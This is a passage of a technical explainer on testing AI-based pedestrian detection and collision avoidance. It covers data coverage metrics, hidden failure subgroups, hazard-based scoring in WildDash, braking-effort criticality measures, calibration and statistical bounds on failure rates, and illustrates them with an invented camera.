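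Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to check the proportions. They tried it on simulation data for two neural networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid another one. They divide the range of each parameter, such as the difference in altitude, into bins (usually 100) and count how many bins contain at least one sample. They then compare the share of samples in each bin with a target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

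D = Σ P · log(P / Q),

where P is the target share of a bin, Q is its share in the data, and the sum runs over all bins. D is zero when the data match the target exactly, and the researchers suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure.

The altitude data filled 89.65 percent of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04 from the target distribution. Most samples lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target spread them over about 2,800 feet in each direction. So a dataset can contain nearly every value and still have very few samples for most of them. Only four of the eight parameters had samples in every bin and matched the target well.

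These ratings depend heavily on the target and the measure. The researchers chose the altitude target by expert judgement, and they note that realistic encounters mostly involve small differences in altitude, so the data may be closer to reality than the target. The same altitude data rated "good" on their second measure, Cramér's V. For this comparison, V = √(Σ (Q − P)² / P), and a value of 0.4 or more counts as a failure.

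The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the invented camera's target is 30 percent night scenes and its test set has 10 percent. The researchers would call the resulting D of 0.15 moderate, but the V of 0.44 is a failure. They present their limits as guidance, not regulation. They require both measures to be acceptable. A manufacturer that chose its measure after seeing the results could nearly always find one it passes.

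Checking one parameter at a time can't reveal missing combinations. A test set might have the right share of night scenes and the right share of rain but no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues check pairs of parameters in a separate step. A test set built to expose hazards can be expected to fail a comparison with ordinary driving, because it deliberately contains far more fog and mud than most drivers meet.

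A program can sort the aircraft data into bins directly because they are numbers. For video, someone first has to record what happens in each scene. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated this step for 90,000 short scenes from Nuro's self-driving cars, checking for 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path.

A mostly automated program, designed by experts, labelled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed.

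On the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, 82 percent of the conflicts SCOUT reported matched the reference labels, and it found 79 percent of the conflicts in those labels. The vision-language model did slightly better, at 86 and 82 percent, but took 69 seconds per scene, compared with 7 for SCOUT and at least 10 minutes for a person. At those speeds, one graphics card would process all 90,000 scenes in about 72 days with the vision-language model and about eight days with SCOUT.

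Since the reference labels came mostly from a program, these percentages measure how often SCOUT's labels match the program's, and a person might label the scenes differently. False reports are a particular problem for rare conflicts. If a type occurs in only three scenes and SCOUT reports it in 20, the testers may think they have enough examples. The 68 types also describe conflicts between vehicles and don't account for weather or light, so the invented camera's manufacturer would have to retrain SCOUT for pedestrians and check visual hazards separately.

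### Neuron coverage

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network. In ordinary software, testers often record which lines of code their tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. This method doesn't work for a neural network, since almost every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

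The invented two-neuron network from the discussion of formal proof shows the weakness of neuron coverage. For an image with brightness values of 0.6 and 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2. With a threshold of zero, both neurons count as activated, so this one image gives 100 percent coverage. An image with values of 0.6 and 0 also activates both neurons, but the output falls to zero and the network misses the pedestrian. A tester who stopped at full coverage after the first image would not try the second.

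Experiments on real networks also found coverage to be of little use. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) modified a method for generating adversarial images so that it also increased neuron coverage. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and led to predictions that were less evenly spread across classes.

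These results are good reason not to accept high neuron coverage as evidence of a thorough test. A tester also can't tell from an inactive neuron what kind of street scene is missing. The results don't rule out every measure based on a network's internal values, however.

### Causes that nobody listed

A system can do well on average and badly on a group of cases that nobody thought to label. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. About 80 percent of the patients with a collapsed lung in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

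The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every image with a collapsed lung above every image without one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model probably relied partly on the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

The researchers describe three ways to find such groups. Specialists can list likely subgroups in advance and label them, people can look through the errors for a common feature, or software can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. The first method, like a hazard checklist, depends on what the specialists think of. The other two start from the results and can expose a cause that nobody listed.

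*Grouping the failures.* If the invented camera misses pedestrians in 60 scenes, an engineer may not notice that umbrellas hide people's heads in eight of them. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, evaluated 99 versions of a procedure that could reveal such a pattern. In the version they recommend, a network trained on general photographs turns each failure image into a list of numbers describing its visual features. Software shortens the lists and clusters images with similar numbers. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common. In an earlier user study by the same group, five images per cluster were enough for this.

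The researchers tested whether the clusters matched real causes by planting known ones. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by darkening them or drawing a mask on a driver's face. They planted nine causes across six networks, though not every cause in every network. The best versions produced clusters in which, on average, 94.3 percent of the images shared one planted cause, and the clusters captured 96.7 percent of the causes. These versions also worked when a cause accounted for less than a tenth of the failures.

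Umbrellas would probably be harder to find. For the two networks that process real road scenes, the researchers planted only noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling, all of which change the whole picture. An umbrella changes a small part of it, so the software might instead group the scenes by their buildings or weather. Cropping each image around the missed pedestrian would help. The researchers also excluded from their main scores any clusters without planted images, because nobody could establish what caused the original failures.

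*Looking for weak subsets.* Clusters of failures don't show how often the system succeeds in similar scenes. If 30 of the 60 missed pedestrians wear dark coats, the coats matter only if they are less common among the pedestrians the system detects. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses all the test images. It converts each image into a form that can be compared with text, then groups images that are alike in content, correct label and the model's prediction. For each group with many errors, it looks for a phrase that fits those images better than it fits the others.

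Domino found 36 percent of 1,235 weak subsets that researchers had planted in natural photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It named the subset correctly in 35 percent of the test settings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 96.7 percent for clustering, because the planted faults and the definitions of success differ. But because Domino missed most of the planted subsets, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are no weak subsets.

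A search through many groups also finds some that look weak by chance. Suppose the software divides 1,500 scenes with pedestrians into 100 groups of 15, and the camera misses 3 percent of pedestrians regardless of group. There is still a 61 percent chance that at least one group has three or more misses, a miss rate of at least 20 percent. So the testers should treat each weak group as a suspicion to check on new scenes of the same kind. If the camera misses pedestrians with umbrellas in the new scenes too, "umbrella hiding the head" belongs on the hazard list.

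### Searching for the worst case

All these methods work with images that someone has already collected. A search in a simulator can create new scenes and use the results to choose the next ones. To test pedestrian braking, the search program can vary the fog, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and pace. It runs a few dozen random scenes and scores each by how close the car came to hitting the pedestrian and how well the system detected the pedestrian. It then alters and combines the most dangerous scenes, runs the new ones, and repeats until it reaches its time limit.

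In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues added decision trees to an evolutionary search. A decision tree divides the scenes by simple conditions, such as "fog above a certain density and pedestrian slower than a certain speed", to show where failures are common, and the search then concentrates there. On an industrial automotive system, it found 78 percent more distinct critical scenes than the same kind of search without the trees. The researchers had planted no faults, so nobody knows what share of the dangerous scenes either search missed.

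The results also depend on the simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, used a search to test a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The search exposed weaknesses in the system in both simulators, but the same scenes produced noticeably different safety violations. This is another reason to restage simulated failures with the real camera, as the collection plan requires.

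*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) argues that testers have to look for the worst case because the variety of possible scenes is too great for ordinary testing. A simple program that draws one object might have 13 settings, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, it can produce 10^39 different images. At 30 images per second, a person sees only about a billion a year.

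Developers usually test a network on randomly chosen images and assume that these represent all the images it will meet. Yuille and Liu doubt that any dataset could be large enough to represent an open world. The most dangerous cases are often rare, and they note that data for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road. An average can also hide large differences, and they cite a detector whose score for the same simulated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. They suggest that testers look systematically for weak points, as engineers do with aeroplanes.

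The huge number of possible images is a strong reason not to rely on an average to rule out rare failures, but it doesn't make the average useless. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of 100 million as for a town of 100,000. In the same way, 3,000 randomly drawn street scenes would give a good estimate of the camera's average miss rate, however many scenes are possible. But drawing street scenes at random is hard in practice, and a condition that occurs in one scene in 100,000 will probably not appear among those 3,000.

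Yuille and Liu make an exception for tasks with little variety, such as medical imaging, where the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum. The chest drain example shows that a test set can hide a serious weakness even in medical imaging.

Yuille and Liu recommend worst-case search mainly for systems built from understandable parts, because testers can use those parts to predict where the system is likely to fail. Deep networks lack this structure, so testers have to search by trial and error. An unrestricted search will always find a failure, such as not detecting a man in black who is almost completely hidden behind a lorry in thick fog. Testers need to restrict the search to scenes that the camera ought to handle, then estimate how often the failures would occur on real streets.

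### Failures found in use

Some failures come to light only after a product is on the road. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars with "Full Self-Driving" software, a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. The agency had identified four crashes in which a car with the software on entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

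NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can lead to a more detailed engineering analysis and then a recall. A preliminary evaluation doesn't establish that a defect exists. The agency set out to examine whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and whether Tesla had changed the software in ways that affect its performance in such conditions.

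The CV-HAZOP checklist had included glare, fog and particles since 2015, so these crashes don't reveal a new hazard. They also don't show that Tesla failed to test for these conditions, because a company may have many foggy scenes in its test set and still release software that handles fog badly, or that handles most fog well but fails in a rare kind. Calculating a failure rate from the four crashes would require knowing how far the cars had driven in poor visibility.

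Answering NHTSA's question about detecting poor visibility requires negative test cases, such as a road completely hidden by dust, where the software should slow the car down or alert the driver in time.

For the invented camera, each failure in use should lead to more than one new test image. Suppose a car fails to brake for a man on a dusty road beside a building site. The engineers should check whether the hazard list includes dust, whether the test set contains any, and how the camera did on those scenes. If dust was missing from the list, they add it, following Zendel and colleagues, who said that lessons from systems in operation should feed back into the checklist. If dust was on the list and the camera had passed, they need to find out how this scene differed. They then stage a series with different amounts of dust, sun angles and clothing, because developers could make the camera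 pass on the original image alone and leave it just as likely to fail at the next building site.

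## Scoring results so that dangerous failures show

Suppose the manufacturer has fixed many of the camera's weaknesses and runs all 3,000 scenes again. The camera now gets six scenes wrong, all of them missed pedestrians, so it gets 99.8 percent right. But four of the six misses are among the 60 scenes set on rainy nights. Each of those scenes contains a pedestrian, so the camera misses 6.7 percent of pedestrians in those conditions. Four misses are too few for a precise rate, but someone who saw only the overall score wouldn't know there was a problem to investigate.

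The 99.8 percent also includes scenes without a pedestrian, where the camera can't miss anyone. If 1,800 of the scenes contain a pedestrian, the camera misses one in 300, not one in 500.

### When large objects outweigh small ones

The share of correct pixels is a poor score for segmentation because people often take up little of the image. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high fills 0.05 percent of a 2048 by 1024 image.

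Intersection over union (IoU) is better, but the result depends on how testers average it. Suppose 11 test images show one pedestrian each. One pedestrian is close to the car and fills 100,000 pixels, while the other ten are far away and fill 1,000 each. The system outlines the near one perfectly and misses the rest. If the testers add up the pixels from all the images before dividing, the IoU for pedestrians is 100,000/110,000, or 0.91. If they calculate it for each image and then average, it is 1/11, or 0.09. The WildDash benchmark averages by image because it treats each frame as a separate test case.

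WildDash2 uses panoptic quality (PQ), which counts objects. A predicted object matches a true one if both have the same class and their IoU is above 0.5. For each class,

PQ = sum of the IoUs of all matches / (true positives + ½ false positives + ½ false negatives).

In the example there is one perfect match and ten false negatives, so the PQ is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17.

By this measure, labelling a van as a lorry lowers the score more than missing the van, because the error produces both a false negative and a false positive. Zendel and colleagues therefore also score results by broad groups such as "vehicle". A model they trained on Mapillary Vistas scored 37.6 percent with exact labels and 57.7 percent with groups. The group score is often more relevant to braking.

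### How much a hazard lowers the score

The severity tags in WildDash let testers measure how much each hazard affects a system. For each hazard group, they calculate the mIoU separately for frames where the severity is none, low and high. The impact is then

impact = 1 − min(mIoU_low, mIoU_high) / max(mIoU_none, mIoU_low).

Low-severity frames appear in both parts of the fraction because they are border cases between affected and unaffected images. (The 2018 paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped, but the version on the WildDash website reproduces the paper's results.)

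Zendel and colleagues tested a model trained on all the public images in Mapillary Vistas. The model scored 29.8 on the hidden part of WildDash. The table gives its mIoU, in percent, for six of the ten hazard groups.

| Hazard group | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Visible bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
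| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Objects hiding others | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

For overexposure, the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 0.47, so the model loses nearly half its score. The average of 29.8 does not show this loss.

The blur result is harder to interpret. The model scored higher on strongly blurred frames than on sharp ones, but the impact of blur is still 0.08 because the formula uses the lower score from the slightly blurred frames. Strong blur is unlikely to help a network, so the strongly blurred frames probably happen to show easier streets.

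The formula can't show an improvement, because its numerator is never above mIoU_low and its denominator is never below it, so the impact can't be negative. The impact is zero only if the scores stay level or rise with severity. If a hazard has no effect and the three scores differ only by chance, five of their six possible orders still give a positive impact. Testers should therefore publish all three scores and the number of frames behind each, and treat a small impact as possible noise.

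Hazards also tend to occur together, or in particular places. The same model scored 31.3 in cities but only 19.6 in tunnels. The researchers attribute the gap to low light, bare surfaces and the rarity of tunnels in the training data. If many of the strongly underexposed frames show tunnels, the impact of 0.34 is partly due to bare walls and unfamiliar scenes.

Such confounding can make a harmless condition look dangerous. Suppose the invented camera misses 2.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night, and rain makes no difference. The testers have 200 rainy scenes, 120 of them at night, and 200 dry scenes, 40 of them at night. The camera misses 14 pedestrians in the rain and 8 in dry weather, so rain seems to nearly double the miss rate. The difference disappears when the testers compare rainy nights with dry nights and rainy days with dry days. The collection plan reserves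 half of the high-severity scenes for a single severe hazard to help testers separate effects like these.

### Whether the difference could be chance

For WildDash2, Zendel and colleagues added a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every frame with the hazard to every frame without it and counts how often the frame with the hazard scores lower. If the hazard has no effect, this should happen in about half of the pairs. The p-value is the probability of getting a count at least this lopsided if the hazard has no effect. The researchers called a result significant if p was below 0.05. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any distribution, and the subsets can differ in size.

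Suppose three rainy frames score 20, 25 and 31, and four dry frames score 28, 33, 36 and 40. The rainy frame scores lower in 11 of the 12 rainy-dry pairs. There are 35 ways to divide seven scores into groups of three and four, and four of them are at least this lopsided in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 4/35, or 0.11. Even if the rainy frame scored lower in all 12 pairs, the p-value would be 0.06, so a test with this few frames can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

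The researchers tested two models. They trained the first on Mapillary Vistas, and made the second by training the first further on a mix of Mapillary Vistas and WildDash2. The table shows how much seven of the ten hazard groups lowered panoptic quality.

| Hazard group | Mapillary Vistas only | p | With WildDash2 added | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverings on the road | −46.6% | 0.0002 | −21.0% | 0.0008 |
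| Particles | −30.0% | 0.0007 | −14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | −28.7% | 0.0015 | −26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | 0.0003 | −11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Blur | −22.6% | 0.0028 | −15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | 0.0060 | −6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Unusual appearance | −12.3% | 0.1502 | −6.1% | 0.1115 |

Snow, leaves and other coverings on the road nearly halved the first model's score, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 12.3 percent drop for unusual people and vehicles was not statistically significant, but it might still be real. The hidden part of WildDash2 has 632 positive frames. If the mix there is the same as in the whole dataset, only about three of them show people or vehicles of very unusual appearance, which is too few to settle the question. A manufacturer should collect more such scenes before ruling out the hazard.

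Zendel and colleagues interpret the second model's higher p-values as a sign that it generalizes better. Its smaller performance drops support this, but p-values alone are a poor measure of progress. Particles still reduce the second model's performance by 14.8 percent, and a manufacturer would want to know why, even though the p-value of 0.0595 is just above the significance limit.

Testing many groups can also produce significant results by chance. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40 percent. A common correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which makes it 0.005 here. For the first model, five hazards have p-values below this limit: road coverings, underexposure, particles, windscreen and blur. Overexposure doesn't, although it had the largest impact in the 2018 test of a different model.

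### Scoring the cases a system should refuse

WildDash accepts either "invalid" or the best available label for each pixel of a negative case. In 2018, Zendel and colleagues reported results for three models with the same architecture.

| Training images | mIoU on positive cases | mIoU on negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 2,975 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas, a similar number | 27.4 | 12.9 |
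| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Training on six times as many images from Mapillary Vistas raised the positive score by only 2.4 points but more than doubled the negative score. There were 15 negative images, so a few of them could account for much of that increase.

The third model was much less confident about altered and out-of-scope pictures than about normal ones. Developers can therefore mark every pixel below a certain confidence as invalid. The WildDash website calls this a "quick /dirty hack" but allows it if developers treat all frames the same way. If they set the threshold too high, they lose points on the positive cases.

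The website also publishes an overall average in which negative cases count for 18.6 percent, their share of the hidden frames. That share depends on how many negative cases the team collected, not on how often a camera fails in traffic. The manufacturer of the invented camera should report two separate rates. For example, the camera might correctly signal that it can't see in 141 of the 150 negative scenes (94 percent) and wrongly give that signal in 57 of the other 2,850 (2 percent). The nine negative scenes in which it gives no signal need the closest attention.

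### Weighing an error by the harm it could do

All the scores so far give the same weight to missing a person on a distant pavement as to missing one in front of the car. The simplest way to distinguish these cases is by time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. At 50 km/h, a person standing on the road 50 metres ahead is 3.6 seconds away, and one 20 metres ahead is 1.4 seconds away.

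Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues turn such figures into braking effort. In Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, the deceleration needed to avoid an object moving at constant speed is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If the invented camera detects the person at 50 metres, the car has to brake at 2.1 m/s², which is gentle. At 20 metres it needs 6.1 m/s², an emergency stop. Below about 14 metres, it would need more than the 10 m/s² that the researchers take as the limit for a car, and a wet road allows less.

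The score for a missed object is the highest braking demand while the system fails to detect it. The score for a false detection is the total speed the car would lose while the error lasts. For 19 seconds in one recording, a tracker reported a vehicle that wasn't there. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

Counting errors can rank systems differently from adding up their effects. On the nuScenes dataset, the AB3DMOT tracker produced 36,239 false cars and CenterPoint produced 40,172, but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and would have slowed the vehicle by about 50 percent more in total. BEVFusion, which combines camera and LiDAR, had by far the fewest false cars, but the cars it missed would have required the most braking in total. Combining the two kinds of error into a single score would require deciding how many false cars are as bad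 as one missed car.

Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. But many of the errors above the thresholds are harmless too, because the filter that selects possible collisions doesn't account for lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues also used the same confidence threshold for all three systems, which may suit one better than another. They recommend using the measures to find failures worth studying, not to certify safety.

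Pedestrians are a particular problem for any measure based on a predicted collision. A child standing on the kerb isn't on a collision course until she steps into the road, and by then it may be too late to brake. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes time-based measures for treating only colliding vehicles as critical. *EPSM* (2025) gives a missed pedestrian the maximum criticality score within about 5 or 6 metres of the car, whatever their direction. That covers a child on the kerb next to the car but not one 20 metres ahead, so the manufacturer would need a larger zone along the car's path.

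*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe missed detections and excludes hidden objects from the score. Excluding a car parked behind a wall makes sense, but if the filter also removed a woman half hidden by a van, the score would leave out one of the most dangerous cases.

### Judging errors by what the car does

An error in position can matter as much as a missed object. If a detector places a lorry two metres too close, the car brakes early, but if it places the lorry two metres too far away, the car may brake too late. The usual overlap scores can be the same for both errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object.

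Their group had earlier compared several scores with collision rates in a driving simulator. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual detection score, and 0.806 for the nuScenes detection score. Averaging the nuScenes score with their own raised the correlation to 0.925.

Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans the car's path, to put more weight on the side of each object facing the car. Its collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs, while its nuScenes detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46. A developer choosing by detection score would have picked the version that collided more often.

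A tester can also run the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, once with the detector's output and once with the ground truth, and compare the two plans. If they are the same, the error had no effect on that decision. A difference isn't always dangerous, since the car may just be slowing down earlier than necessary. The results also depend on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares two modes of a detector, one of which finds 12 percentage points more of the objects. The choice of mode affected how closely the plan followed the real driver's path in 104 of 1,440 traffic situations with one planner, but in only 30 with another. An error that is harmless now may therefore become dangerous after the planner is updated.

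For the invented camera, the braking software acts after three consecutive detections, so the order of the misses matters. Suppose three pedestrians are each 42 metres away when they come into view, the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the camera takes ten images a second. The camera detects each pedestrian in 20 of the next 30 images, a detection rate of 67 percent for all three. If it misses the last ten, the car starts braking after the third image. If it misses the first ten, the car starts braking with only 24 metres left. If it misses every third image, it never makes three detections in a row, and the car doesn't brake at all.

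The testers should therefore count a scene as a miss if the third consecutive detection comes too late for the car to stop, and record the distance left at that moment. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also includes detection time in its score, along with distance and collision risk.

### Whether the system's confidence is justified

Detectors usually attach a confidence to each box, and other software may use that confidence to decide whether to brake. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 contain a pedestrian.

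Good calibration overall can hide overconfidence in a subset. Suppose the invented camera reports 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. That total could include 760 of 800 daytime boxes (95 percent) but only 140 of 200 nighttime boxes (70 percent). The testers would find this only by checking calibration separately for each hazard. Even then, calibration wouldn't account for pedestrians the camera misses, because the camera assigns confidence only to the boxes it reports.

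Segmentation networks give a probability for every class at each pixel, so when a network misses a person, its probabilities may still show uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is zero if the network gives one class, such as "road", a probability of 1, and highest if all classes are equally likely. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) reports that entropy caught a high share of misclassified pixels in three models on three datasets. Testers also need the false alarm rate, because flagging every pixel would catch all the errors.

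### Choosing which frames to examine first

Testers rarely have time to study every image, so they have to choose. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a method for choosing the frames and for reporting the results when some conditions are rare. (RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a slice is a subset.)

The trial used a large language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest risky conditions for detecting pedestrians in cities. Hüger reduced the list to six that simple rules could find, such as low brightness for night scenes. Each condition's weight depends on how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is for the detector, and how likely a good average score is to make people trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of its conditions' weights, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty.

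| Condition | Weight | Share of the 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% |

A frame with a crowd, a distant pedestrian and someone possibly hidden by a vehicle scores 0.46. Hüger gave glare and blur low weights because they seemed less frequent in these frames. This reasoning is questionable, since a condition that is rare in a dataset can be common on the road.

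The experiment used 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and a small detector, YOLOv8n. Hüger chose 200 frames in each of three ways and counted those that had at least one of the six conditions and at least one missed pedestrian. These made up 34.0 percent of the frames chosen at random, 35.0 percent of those chosen by simple hand-written rules, and 98.5 percent of those chosen for having the highest risk scores.

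Most of this improvement comes from how the experiment counts failures. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero, so a missed pedestrian in one of them didn't count. A random sample of 200 should contain about 73 frames with a nonzero score, and 68 frames in the sample counted as failures, which suggests that about 93 percent of nonzero-score frames contain a miss. Drawing all 200 frames at random from that group would therefore have reached about 93 percent, and the weights added only the last few percentage points.

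Finding failures was also easy because the detector missed 95.5 percent of the pedestrians in the random sample. It missed fewer in the high-risk sample, 87.3 percent, although those frames should have been harder. This is because the tags for small, hidden and crowded pedestrians depend on the same detector finding people. If it detects nobody on a street full of pedestrians, the frame gets none of those tags and may never reach the testers. Hüger acknowledges this link and says the figures don't measure the detector's general robustness.

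The reporting rule, which is more useful, requires testers to publish every result and state which risky conditions have too few examples. The high-risk sample contained two night frames and none with glare, so it provides no evidence about either condition. For the invented camera, a report might list "darkness with rain, 4 of 60 missed" next to "low sun with a smeared windscreen, 0 of 3 missed, too few to judge". Without that note, the second result would look better than the first.

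### Which score for which decision

The manufacturer can summarize the camera's six misses in three ways. To calculate the exposure-weighted rate, we assume that 5 percent of the scenes a car encounters are both dark and rainy.

| Score | Miss rate | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the test set | 0.2% | Whether a new version of the software is better on the same scenes |
| Worst subset | 6.7% | Which weakness to fix next, or which conditions to exclude from the ODD |
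| Weighted by exposure | 0.4% | How many failures to expect in use |

The average depends on the quotas in the collection plan. If the team doubled the number of rainy nights, the average would get worse without any change to the camera. The score on the worst subset doesn't depend on that mix, but a subset may score worst only by chance.

The exposure-weighted miss rate is the closest to the actual rate on the road, provided the manufacturer knows how often each condition occurs. But it can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. In a dry city where only 0.5 percent of scenes are rainy nights, the weighted rate falls to 0.1 percent, even though the camera misses one in 15 pedestrians on those nights. The manufacturer should therefore also set a maximum miss rate for each important subset.

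Suppose the next version of the software misses five pedestrians instead of six, but all five are on rainy nights. The average miss rate falls to 0.17 percent, while the rate on rainy nights rises to 8.3 percent. The one extra miss on rainy nights could be chance, but a manufacturer that looked only at the average would release the new version without checking whether it was.

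## How many test images are enough

If the manufacturer collected another 3,000 scenes in the same way, the camera might miss three or ten pedestrians instead of six. A test therefore gives a range of plausible miss rates, and the upper end matters most for safety. The range narrows as the number of scenes grows.

### The zero-failure bound

The simplest case is a test without any failures. If a system fails on a share p of all scenes, it passes one randomly chosen scene with probability 1 − p and passes n independent scenes with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

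(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every scene. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. The probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

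When failures occur, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. The table shows this reasoning applied to the hidden positive images in WildDash and to the invented camera.

| Test | Scenes | Failures | Measured rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subset with no misses | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| WildDash, hidden positive images | 141 | 0 | 0% | 2.1% |
| The whole test set with no misses | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
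| The whole test set as it turned out | 3,000 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% |
| Only the scenes with a pedestrian | 1,800 | 6 | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| Rainy nights | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 14.6% |

So even a system that handled all 141 WildDash images correctly might fail on one in 50 similar images. The limit also depends on the confidence level, and at 99 percent it rises to 4.6/n. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, note that carmakers sometimes use only 50 percent confidence for components, which lowers the limit to 0.7/n. At that level, 3,000 scenes without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.023 percent, but a system with exactly that rate would have an even chance of passing.

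Measuring a failure rate precisely takes far more scenes than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers must observe about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20 percent of its value. If the camera misses a pedestrian in 0.2 percent of scenes, testers need about 48,000 scenes to observe that many failures.

### Failure rates too low to test

Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of 10^-8 failures per driving hour. By the rule of 3/n, testers would need about 3 × 10^8 driving hours without a failure to support a claim that a vehicle meets this limit. That would take one car about 34,000 years of driving day and night, or 1,000 cars about 34 years. Even at this limit, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about three failures a year in total.

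Two 1993 papers explained why engineers can't demonstrate failure rates this low by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

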